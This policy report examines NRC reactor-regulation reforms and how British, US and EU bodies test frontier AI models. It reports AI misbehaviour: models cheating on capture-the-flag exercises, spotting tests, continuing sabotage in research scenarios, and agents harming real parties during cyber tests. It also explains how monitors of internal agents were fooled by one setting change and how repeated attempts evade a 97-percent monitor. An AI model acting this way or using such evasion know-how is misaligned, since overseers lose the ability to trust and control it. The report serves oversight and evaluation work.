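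Reviews have since become faster. In September 2026 the NRC approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months, compared with an original estimate of 36 for such a licence. *Chairman Capito Opening Statement at Hearing to Examine Proposed NRC FY2027 Budget* reports that the NRC also renewed a reactor's licence in nearly half the time and at nearly half the cost that had been normal two years earlier. Senator Capito, who chairs the committee that oversees the NRC, supports the reforms.

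The NRC managed this with fewer people, which seems to contradict the FDA study. The NRC's leaders credit simpler procedures. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell also attributed the speed to reviewing applications more or less one at a time, and said the NRC would find it harder to meet its deadlines when several arrived together. Speed is also a poor measure of whether reviewers found the faults in a design.

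#### Independence and the AI Now Institute's criticism

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before. That summer Seth Cohen, a lawyer who had entered government through Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, told Energy Department officials to assume that the NRC would "do whatever we tell the NRC to do", according to records cited in ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials also joined the board steering the NRC's reforms. The White House replied that long-time NRC experts were carrying out the work.

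The agency that took over the AEC's promotional work in 1974 later became part of the Energy Department. The department's place on the board therefore restores some of the influence over regulation that Congress had meant to remove.

In *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, Adam Stein argues that critics misunderstand the law. The NRC must be independent of the nuclear industry, but it has never been fully independent of the rest of government, and only its commissioners can issue a reactor licence. Stein's legal point is sound but only partly reassuring, because the pressure on the AEC's regulators in 1971 came from inside the government as well as from industry. White House influence has also become an issue for the government's AI testing centre.

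Writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the government is weakening nuclear safety to supply electricity for AI. The order lists AI among the industries that need more nuclear power. It also tells the NRC to reconsider the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, with no safe level, and the principle that operators should keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Guerra and Khlaaf object that the government has no well-tested replacement for either, and that a regulator under political pressure will accept more risk to the public. They also doubt that rushing will help, because large plants often take 10 to 20 years to develop.

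They are less persuasive when they insist that AI cannot speed up the writing of licensing documents without defeating the purpose of a review. That depends on whether engineers still check and understand what they submit. Their worry about independence has more support, because several of the NRC's changes reduce outside or independent checking:

- In March 2026 Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported a proposal to cut annual inspection hours by 40 percent, though not the work of resident inspectors. One NRC employee told her that inspectors had "found stuff the plants did not find".
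- A rule completed in October lets applicants reuse data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects. The NRC says it will still review every application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.
- A rule published in November narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee will lose its regular reviews of safety research and its right to a reply when it proposes a new rule. It takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections.

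The advisory committee's history suggests that the third change is risky. In the 1960s the committee was the first to warn the AEC that a melted core might escape from a large reactor's containment building, and it pressed the agency to investigate. The NRC can still ask for the committee's advice, but NRC officials may not know what to ask.

#### Staff and budget

The NRC's workforce fell 16 percent, from 2,957 employees in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026, according to figures Freedom Bunker cites from GAO, the congressional auditor. About 740 people left and 270 joined. The NRC dismissed only four of those who left. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, attributes most of the net loss to voluntary retirements, though the reforms may still have influenced people's decisions to leave. Annual attrition rose from 7.6 to 12.4 percent in fiscal year 2025, while a federal hiring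 freeze kept the agency from replacing many of those who left. Most of the people GAO interviewed were not worried about the NRC's ability to ensure safety.

The NRC requested $892.3 million for the 2027 budget year, about 8 percent less than the year before, and 2,606 full-time posts, 7 percent fewer, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026). Even the smaller budget would pay for more people than the NRC employed in June, so its immediate difficulty was hiring and keeping staff. A 2024 law had given it power to hire directly, offer higher pay and award bonuses. GAO found that by July 2026 the NRC had used only the bonuses, paying $335,000 to 18 people. The NRC was still developing the planning tool to show which skills it lacked.

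In November 2025 the administration said that the NRC would have to grow to handle the reactors it wanted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulatory agency will expand, not shrink, for nuclear buildout, Trump official says* (2025). By the spring of 2026 new hires had begun to outnumber departures. But if attrition stayed at 12.4 percent, the NRC would need about 307 recruits a year just to stay at its June size, more than it had hired in the previous two years combined. Recruits also cannot immediately replace the people who left. Crowell told senators that the agency had lost its most experienced staff and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, as FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports.

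## How governments test advanced AI systems

A government that keeps its specialists must also give them a way to examine AI models. After 1852, a steamboat inspector had a prescribed boiler test and could refuse a certificate if the boiler failed. But AI evaluators usually have no legal limit to apply. They often have to invent the test, and they work with whatever access the developer grants. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published enough about its methods for outsiders to follow most of the process. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* explains that AISI tests models and shares the findings with their developers, but does not approve or ban them.

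### Agreeing access and naming the harm

Developers give the UK's AISI access to models before release under voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Developers and testers must agree on which version of the model the testers will get, how long they can use it and how much of its reasoning (the text a model writes while it works towards an answer) they can see. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) could read the full reasoning of the Anthropic models they tested, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5. Without the full reasoning, testers who see a model do a task badly have less evidence about whether it was trying.

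The version tested matters because publicly sold models refuse many dangerous requests. A tester who has only that version may not be able to tell a model that can't plan a cyberattack from one that can but refuses. AISI therefore disables some safety filters for its cyber tests and gives models open internet access, according to its *Incident Report*. This shows what a model could do for someone who got round its safeguards, but it also makes the test dangerous. In July 2026 some of the agents AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations, and AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It resumed most testing around the start of October, after tightening its internet controls and starting to monitor tests as they ran. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes.

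Developers can also withhold models from government testers. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that AISI would not get to test new models from either company. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold them from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

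Once they have a model, testers must describe the harm they fear precisely enough to test for it. "Cyberattack" is too broad, but they can test whether a criminal who already has a way into a small company's network could use the model to take over the rest without expert help. Souly and colleagues worried instead that an AI research assistant inside an AI company might deliberately do poor work on safety research. Testers study the first risk by telling the model to attack and seeing how far it gets, whereas for the second they give it ordinary work and an opportunity to misbehave.

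### Choosing tasks and getting the model's best performance

AISI's simpler cyber tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a system to reach a hidden string of text. AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must take over through a long chain of steps.

Testers need to know how people would do on such tasks to interpret a model's score. AISI grades the difficulty of its exercises from technical non-expert to expert and estimates how long a skilled person would need. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its November 2025 estimate of eight months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past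 earlier projections* (2026).

In biology, it may be more useful to compare beginners who have the model with beginners who don't, since a model could do great harm just by making an untrained person competent. A British government release from December 2025, DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that models had begun to help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't have done before.

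Testers then have to get the model to perform as well as it can, which evaluators call elicitation. If they don't, a dangerous model can look safe. Results depend heavily on how many tokens, or fragments of text, the model may read and write during an attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, gave six models between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt on five sets of difficult tasks, 10 to 1,000 times the usual allowance. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of room, and submit another answer if they judged the first to be wrong. The researchers also used AISI's results from two cyber tests.

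Scores on several of the tests, including the cyber ones, kept rising well past the usual computing budgets. Newer models generally gained more from a large budget, so testing with a small one understates both what models can do and how much they have improved. McFadyen and colleagues therefore want evaluators to report a curve of scores against computing power instead of a single number. The curve would indicate what users with different resources could do with the model, from an ordinary criminal to a well-funded state.

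The testers' own scores may still be too low, because they deliberately used simple methods and did not tailor them to each test. In half the runs on the five main tests and in all the cyber runs, they also told the model whether it had succeeded, which could push scores up. This feedback is fairly realistic in a cyber test, because a hacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked. A doctor gets no such signal after giving advice, so the medical scores call for more caution.

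### Scoring the attempt, testing the safeguards and reporting

AISI gives partial credit on its cyber ranges. A model that completes 25 of 32 steps in an attack is much closer to being dangerous than one that stops after two, though neither completes the attack.

Testers also need to read what the model did during a test. AISI checked five models for cheating on capture-the-flag exercises and found that all of them sometimes used shortcuts or prohibited actions. The rates ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. If testers counted cheating as solving the exercise, they would overestimate the model's hacking skill and miss that it had broken the rules.

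Nobody can read every record of a large test. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading a sample that deliberately includes some runs with warning signs, such as hitting a limit or succeeding suspiciously fast. A model that solves hard tasks but fails easy ones also deserves a closer look.

Safeguard testing is done separately and needs the version of the model that customers will use. Testers try to make the model do things it should refuse. They record how much time and skill this took, whether one method works across many kinds of request (a "universal jailbreak"), and whether the company's monitoring detected the attempts. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes in one generation of models to several hours in the next, which is still not much for a determined criminal. They found some way around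 the safeguards of every system they tested.

After an evaluation, the developer needs enough detail to reproduce each fault and fix it before release. Ministers need to know how the model could harm the country and how they should respond. A public report has to leave out anything that would help an attacker. AISI can report alarming findings to the developer and the government, but its evaluation is not an inspection because it has no pass mark.

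### The April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its test results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The testers told the model to attack and gave it network access, so the tests measured its ability to attack, not whether it would do so on its own initiative.

| Test | Result | Comparison |
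|---|---|---|
| Expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, five runs each, up to 50 million tokens | 73% success | No model could complete one before April 2025 |
| "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, ten runs, up to 100 million tokens | Completed in 3 of 10 runs; 22 steps on average | The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps; AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours |
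| "Cooling Tower", an attack on a simulated industrial control system | Not completed | The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing part of the network |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten runs. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 7 to 65 percent. Even the low end is worrying if an attacker can keep trying. In five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 30 percent at the lowest rate and 83 percent at the observed rate of 30 percent.

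The model was still improving when it reached the token limit, so AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. Its failure on Cooling Tower shows very little about its ability to handle industrial systems, because it never got far enough to be properly tested on them.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and lacked much of the security software a real company might use, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, and planned to build simulated networks with active defences to find out.

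By mid-May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, Help Net Security reports. With only ten runs of each version, the rise from three to six completions of The Last Ones could be due to chance. But the model could now complete Cooling Tower, less than six weeks after Anthropic had announced the model. An official who had used the April result to reassure power companies would have had to correct that advice.

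### From evaluation to assurance

AISI's results did not settle whether Anthropic should release the model. Someone also has to relate those results to how people would use the model and decide how much risk is acceptable. Engineers in other industries often do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring offshore oil operators to produce a safety case, which the regulator examines for flaws.

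To make a safety case, a developer starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each is small enough to support with evidence. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues, some of them at AISI, published a template for arguing that a model is too weak to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The developer first lists the ways the harm could happen. It then finds tasks that any model capable of causing the harm could do, and shows that its own model fails them even when testers try hard to bring out its best performance.

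Anthropic could not have used this argument for Mythos Preview and small, weakly defended networks after April. A developer in that position has to argue that its safeguards and monitoring will stop attackers from using the ability. Suppose that it claims its online service will cause fewer than five successful takeovers of small companies' networks a year. It expects 200 serious attempts a year. Its safeguards let 5 percent through, the model then succeeds 30 percent of the time, and monitoring misses half of the successful attacks. The expected number is

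200 × 0.05 × 0.30 × 0.5 = 1.5 takeovers a year

These inputs are invented, but a reviewer can use them to see which ones matter most. If the model's true success rate is 65 percent, the answer rises to about 3 and the claim still holds. If a published jailbreak gets half of all attempts past the safeguards, the answer is 15. The claim therefore depends much more on the safeguards than on the exact score in the cyber range, and evidence about safeguards can go out of date overnight. Multiplying the figures assumes that they are independent, but an attacker skilled enough to get past the safeguards is probably better than average at hiding from the monitors.

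As with any stage gate, a government should settle the limit of five takeovers before it sees the developer's estimate.

A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard, although its safety case had recently been completed. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared and checked the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because of its long record, and had missed the fire hazard. A reviewer of an AI safety case needs enough skill to challenge its argument, and the safety case should list in advance the events that would invalidate it, such as a new jailbreak or a large jump in the model's abilities.

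### What to inspect besides the model

Much of the evidence for a safety case is inside the company. Testers can spend months on a model and learn nothing about whether a thief could copy it or what the company's staff let it do.

| What to examine | Why it matters | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Security of the model's files | A thief could run the model without its safeguards | Company security staff |
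| Training records | They can show which behaviour the company rewarded, and whether the model saw the test questions in advance | Company researchers; the EU's AI Office can request documentation |
| Internal use | Employees may give a model wide permissions long before its release | Company staff; outside evaluators by invitation; California receives summaries of risk assessments |
| Incident handling | Past failures show whether monitoring works and whether managers act on warnings | Company staff; invited investigators; California and the EU require reports of serious incidents |

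Most outside evaluators have tested models through a remote connection and seen almost nothing of the company's internal workings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving evaluators the kind of access an employee has, usually in the company's offices, so that they can examine its systems, interview staff and read internal documents. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in this report is the resident inspector at a nuclear plant.

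The first trial took place at Anthropic in March 2026. One employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Changing a single setting could make the monitoring system misidentify an agent's activity and be much less likely to check it. METR thought nobody would have spotted this without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This is fairly good evidence that working inside a company can reveal faults that testing the model alone would miss.

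A second assessment followed in July and August, when METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in at Hugging Face. They could ask staff how OpenAI had assembled the data and request fuller records, but they could not query the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. There was also so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

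Neither assessment was a general inspection of the company, and neither examined training records or the security of model files as a separate subject. Charnock and colleagues want future assessments to cover monitoring, the restrictions on internal agents, and the model's behaviour throughout training. They leave the security of model files for later. Under their proposal, evaluators would work continuously and publish at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details, but the evaluators would control the rest of the report and say whether a redaction affected its conclusions.

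The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators. The promises are voluntary, and companies have reason to be cautious because an evaluator may overhear trade secrets and later join a competitor. Companies can reduce that risk with supervised rooms, company laptops and cooling-off periods. A bigger weakness for governments is that Charnock and colleagues would send a concern to officials only if it was very serious or the company had failed to resolve it. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Britain plans to change the law so that officials can learn of serious AI incidents and near misses and review them properly.

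### Limits of the tests and what can be done about them

Six days was too short for the investigation at OpenAI, and extra staff would have helped only if they had access to the data. The best remedy is continuous access, with the contracts, security checks and computer accounts in place before anything goes wrong. If a company will not agree to this, evaluators can return at regular intervals and after any serious incident or major change. They can also keep testing a model after its release, when the deadline has passed and they can see how people use it.

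#### Tests that wear out

By May 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were completing nearly all the longest tasks in one of AISI's cyber suites, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. When a model passes every task, the test can show that it has reached a certain level but not how far it exceeds it. AISI could make the tasks hard again by allowing fewer tokens, but the test would then be less like a real attack.

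Evaluators therefore have to keep building harder tests and keep some of them secret. Each test is also useful for less time. Suppose the longest task in a new suite is eight times as long as those a current model can complete. Models would reach that length after three doublings of their time horizon. This would take 24 months at the rate AISI estimated in November 2025, but only 14 at the rate it estimated in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed above even the faster trend.

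#### Models that notice the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a frontier model's behaviour because the model's output so often mentioned that it might be in a test.

Souly and colleagues tried to make their tests harder for models to recognise as tests. They had one AI model simulate the users and computer systems around the model under test, and copied the tools and instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. To check whether this worked, they took ordinary programming tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code, reran them in the simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated version. The best model was right only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

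The simulation was much less convincing when the task itself was suspicious. In scenarios that gave models a chance to sabotage research, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 17.1 percent of cases when it reasoned before acting, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3 percent. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models they examined, but they acknowledge that a model might sabotage work only when confident that nobody would catch it. They add that an unusual request might arouse the same suspicion in real use, in which case the test would still be a fair guide to behaviour.

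By April 2026 the results were less reassuring. AISI gave newer models work in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3 percent of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advises caution about these figures, partly because models increasingly detect that they are being tested.

The most direct way to keep a model from recognizing a test is to make the test realistic. Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although it can suspect one without writing so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, urges developers to keep this reasoning readable, because competition may push them towards designs without readable reasoning. Researchers have had some success in altering a model's internal activity to make it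 behave more as it would in ordinary use, but a government can try this only if the developer gives it access to the model's internals.

#### Scores that hide mistakes

Most tests of AI agents record only whether the agent finished the task, so an agent that fails because of a typing error gets the same zero as one that deletes a customer's files. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading such scores can be. The researchers examined a well-known test in which an agent handles airline customers' requests, and found faults in 25 of its 50 tasks. Some had ambiguous instructions, and others had answers marked correct that broke the airline's policy. On the full test, 13 agents completed an average of 20.8 percent of tasks on all five attempts. The average rose to 40 percent once the researchers removed the faulty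 tasks.

The scores hid risks as well as ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored similarly, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when a customer pressed for a refund or upgrade that the policy did not allow. An airline choosing between them on score alone would not have known about this difference.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators read the logs, the step-by-step records of what an agent saw and did. They recognise that logs can run to millions of words and that evaluators need other AI models to search them. Those models make mistakes. When Souly and colleagues used one to look for sabotage, every flagged case they checked by hand was a false alarm. Still, missing a sabotage attempt could do far more harm than spending an hour on a false alarm. Using AI to find suspicious passages and people to judge them seems a reasonable compromise, provided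 that people also read some of the logs the AI did not flag.

#### Ceilings and floors

Evaluators looking for dangerous abilities want to know the best a model can do, because an attacker can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Someone who relies on a model to do a job needs to know how well it does when every attempt has to be right. If a model answers correctly 97 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it is almost certain to get at least one of four tries right, but has only an 89 percent chance (0.97<sup>4</sup>) of getting all four right.

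In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants. Questions about images accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with image questions than with text questions.

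The researchers built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so its failure rates are higher than a random set of easy questions would produce. The test also did not include agents, so it provides no direct evidence about them. But the method is easy to copy. A government could repeat each task, change its wording or setting, and report how often the model succeeds every time as well as how often it succeeds at all. Such testing matters most for AI systems that companies use as safeguards. A monitor that catches a forbidden action 97 times out of 100 scores well, but an agent that can try the same action in four different ways still has a fair chance of getting past it.

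## The AI testing bodies of Britain, the United States and the European Union

Repeating tests and building harder ones requires specialists, computing power and a developer willing to hand over its model. Britain, the United States and the European Union have each created a public body that can do this work. Britain's is the AI Security Institute (AISI). The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The EU's is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. One of its six units oversees the most capable models.

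| | AISI (Britain) | The US centre | The AI Office (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | More than 100 (June 2026) | Total staff less than a third of AISI's (July 2026) | About 36 people on the most capable models, most of them technical (July 2026) |
| Yearly money | £66 million, or about $89 million (June 2026) | $10 million, or $15 million with a loan (July 2026) | €46.5 million for the whole office, perhaps for more than one year (September 2025) |
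| Legal powers over developers | None (July 2026) | None (July 2026) | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines (since 2 August 2026) |
| Access to models | Developers agree to it | Developers agree to it | The Commission can order it |
| Publication | Publishes many of its results | Stopped in June 2026 and had not resumed by November | Had not named the companies it questioned (September 2026) |

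AISI has the most specialists and the most money, but developers don't have to show it their models or act on its findings. The AI Office can require both, but has only about three dozen people to determine which demands to make. The US centre has respected specialists, but a small budget and little say in how officials use its work.

### Britain: staff without powers

The British government set up a taskforce on advanced AI in 2023 with £100 million and made Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, its chair. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. By August 2025 it employed around 250 people, about 90 of them in technical jobs, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In June 2026 it listed more than 100 technical staff. Its other employees include people from the prime minister's office and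 the security services, who presumably know how to bring test results to ministers' attention.

AISI pays more than the normal civil service scale. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, compared base pay for senior or specialist technical jobs:

| Employer | Base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $52,000 to $109,000 |
| AISI | $126,000 to $175,000 |
| METR, the nonprofit evaluator | $200,000 to $340,000 |
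| Leading AI companies' European offices | $241,000 to $422,000, with some jobs above $724,000 |

The company figures exclude shares, which can be worth more than the salary. Even without shares, the midpoint of AISI's pay range is less than half that of the companies' range. Better pay let AISI compete with universities and other public bodies for staff, but it can't be the main reason people left OpenAI or Google DeepMind to work there.

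Some of AISI's senior staff were well known in the field. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team. Chris Summerfield, the research director, came from Oxford and DeepMind. Researchers care who their colleagues will be, so hiring a few senior people early probably made later recruiting easier. AISI could also offer recruits access to unreleased models, priority on public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion, and over £15 million in grants for outside research.

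The government also relaxed its usual rules. Hogarth told Transformer that the founders wanted AISI to work like the "great startups within government", free of much of the civil service's bureaucracy. AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs, which matters in a field with so few experts.

AISI's budget is £66 million a year. Mint also mentions £240 million that AISI received from the government in 2025, presumably to cover several years, since that is more than three and a half times the annual budget. AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, along with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. If AISI spent the £120 million evenly over three years, its yearly budget would rise by about 60 percent, to £106 million.

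This funding does not give AISI authority over AI companies. When OpenAI and Anthropic seemed about to withhold new models in September 2026, neither AISI nor any other British body could have ordered the companies to provide them.

AISI's lack of powers may also have helped it, because companies will probably speak more freely to testers who cannot fine them. Risto Uuk, who works on EU policy at the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit, told Transformer that many AISI staff can concentrate entirely on advanced models because they have no regulations to administer. A law that made AISI a regulator could therefore lose it some goodwill and take up some of its researchers' time, but it would give AISI access that didn't depend on goodwill.

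AISI does have influence. Transformer noted that, by July 2026, the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the US centre. This shows that developers take AISI's work seriously. It is weaker evidence that AISI is better at finding faults than the US centre, because companies choose what to include and the US centre was by then under orders not to publish its assessments. AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Leung advises the prime minister on AI. But if a developer ignored a serious warning, AISI could only take its case to ministers, and Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act for them to use against the company.

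### The United States: skill with little money or standing

The Biden administration created the US centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The centre tests models that developers agree to share, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Transformer reported in July that the centre's technical staff had a reputation for being among the best in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended.

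Congress gave the centre $10 million in the 2026 budget year, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the centre's funds at about $15 million because it adds half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernising technology. Reporters disagree about the gap with Britain because they use different figures for the centre. AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, roughly nine times the smaller figure and six times the larger.

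Either sum is small for this work. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, $10 million would pay for 40 and leave nothing for computing. METR's investigation of one incident, the July break-in at Hugging Face, used computing credits worth 4 percent of the centre's regular budget.

#### What happened to the centre in 2026

In April the centre appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as its director. The White House removed him four days later. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST was also running it, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety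 Are Reporting* (2026).

In May the centre announced that it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, then took the announcement down. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation. People familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times that White House officials had ordered the removal while they were finishing Executive Order 14409.

Then, in June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. Some of their colleagues objected that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. A White House memo on national security that week mentioned security officials but not the centre in its section on AI threats. The centre's staff continued testing models for the government.

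By November the centre had not resumed publishing, although the order's framework had been ready since August and members of Congress had been asking about the halt since the summer. AISI's April report on Mythos Preview shows that a government can publish results without explaining how to carry out the attacks. Without publication, other researchers can't check the centre's work, and the public can't tell whether officials followed its advice.

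Companies that the centre tests have been among its defenders. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve it and give it more money and support. Part of the reason may be that OpenAI prefers a civilian tester without powers to a security agency that could delay its products. But a company also benefits when competent testers find a dangerous fault before its customers do.

#### Moving closer to the White House

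On 12 October the press reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration made decisions about AI. In November two former officials told the Associated Press the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

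The argument for this is reasonable. In June, presidential advisers fought over the export controls on Anthropic's models, while the centre's own tests apparently had little influence. An evaluator who worked beside those advisers could at least explain what a jailbreak report did and did not prove before they acted on it. Supporters also think a more prominent centre might get more money. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", and that it needed them to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty" in government.

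Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrassed it or the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which favours secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. An informal arrangement adds to the problem because outsiders cannot see who gave which instruction. Under the October plan, Cairncross, who had already told the testing centre to stop publishing, would be one of its two supervisors.

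Britain's experience suggests that closeness to political power is not a problem by itself. AISI advertises the prime minister's backing, and its chief technology officer is also the prime minister's adviser, yet it publishes results that companies and ministers may not like. Publication gives its staff some protection, because anyone who wanted to soften a finding would risk visibly contradicting the published results. The US centre would move closer to political power without that protection.

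So far the move has had little visible benefit. Lutnick brought in the two White House officials around April, and by November the centre had the same budget, no permanent director and no public reports. Congress sets the centre's budget, so the White House cannot promise it much more money by itself. Budgets also take a year or more to change, so it may be too early to judge the funding.

#### Bills on its status and funding

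No law sets out the centre's duties, so an administration can change or drop them. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, though Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. The House science committee unanimously approved Obernolte's bill in June 2026.

Obernolte thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it, telling colleagues that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer attributes the withdrawal to a House rule that capped how much such bills could authorise, which for the centre was $20 million. Both explanations may be true. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the larger sum.

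A legal basis would make the centre harder to close and its jobs more secure, which should help it recruit. But the bill would mostly let it continue its present work with somewhat more money, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer. Developers could still decline to share a model, and officials could ignore the test results.

The bill would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and may not welcome a finding that delays an American product. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because of a similar conflict. But the alternatives have conflicts too. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with secret work, but it also has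 a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and the Defense Department buys the models. An independent agency would avoid those conflicts, but it would have no powerful department to defend its budget.

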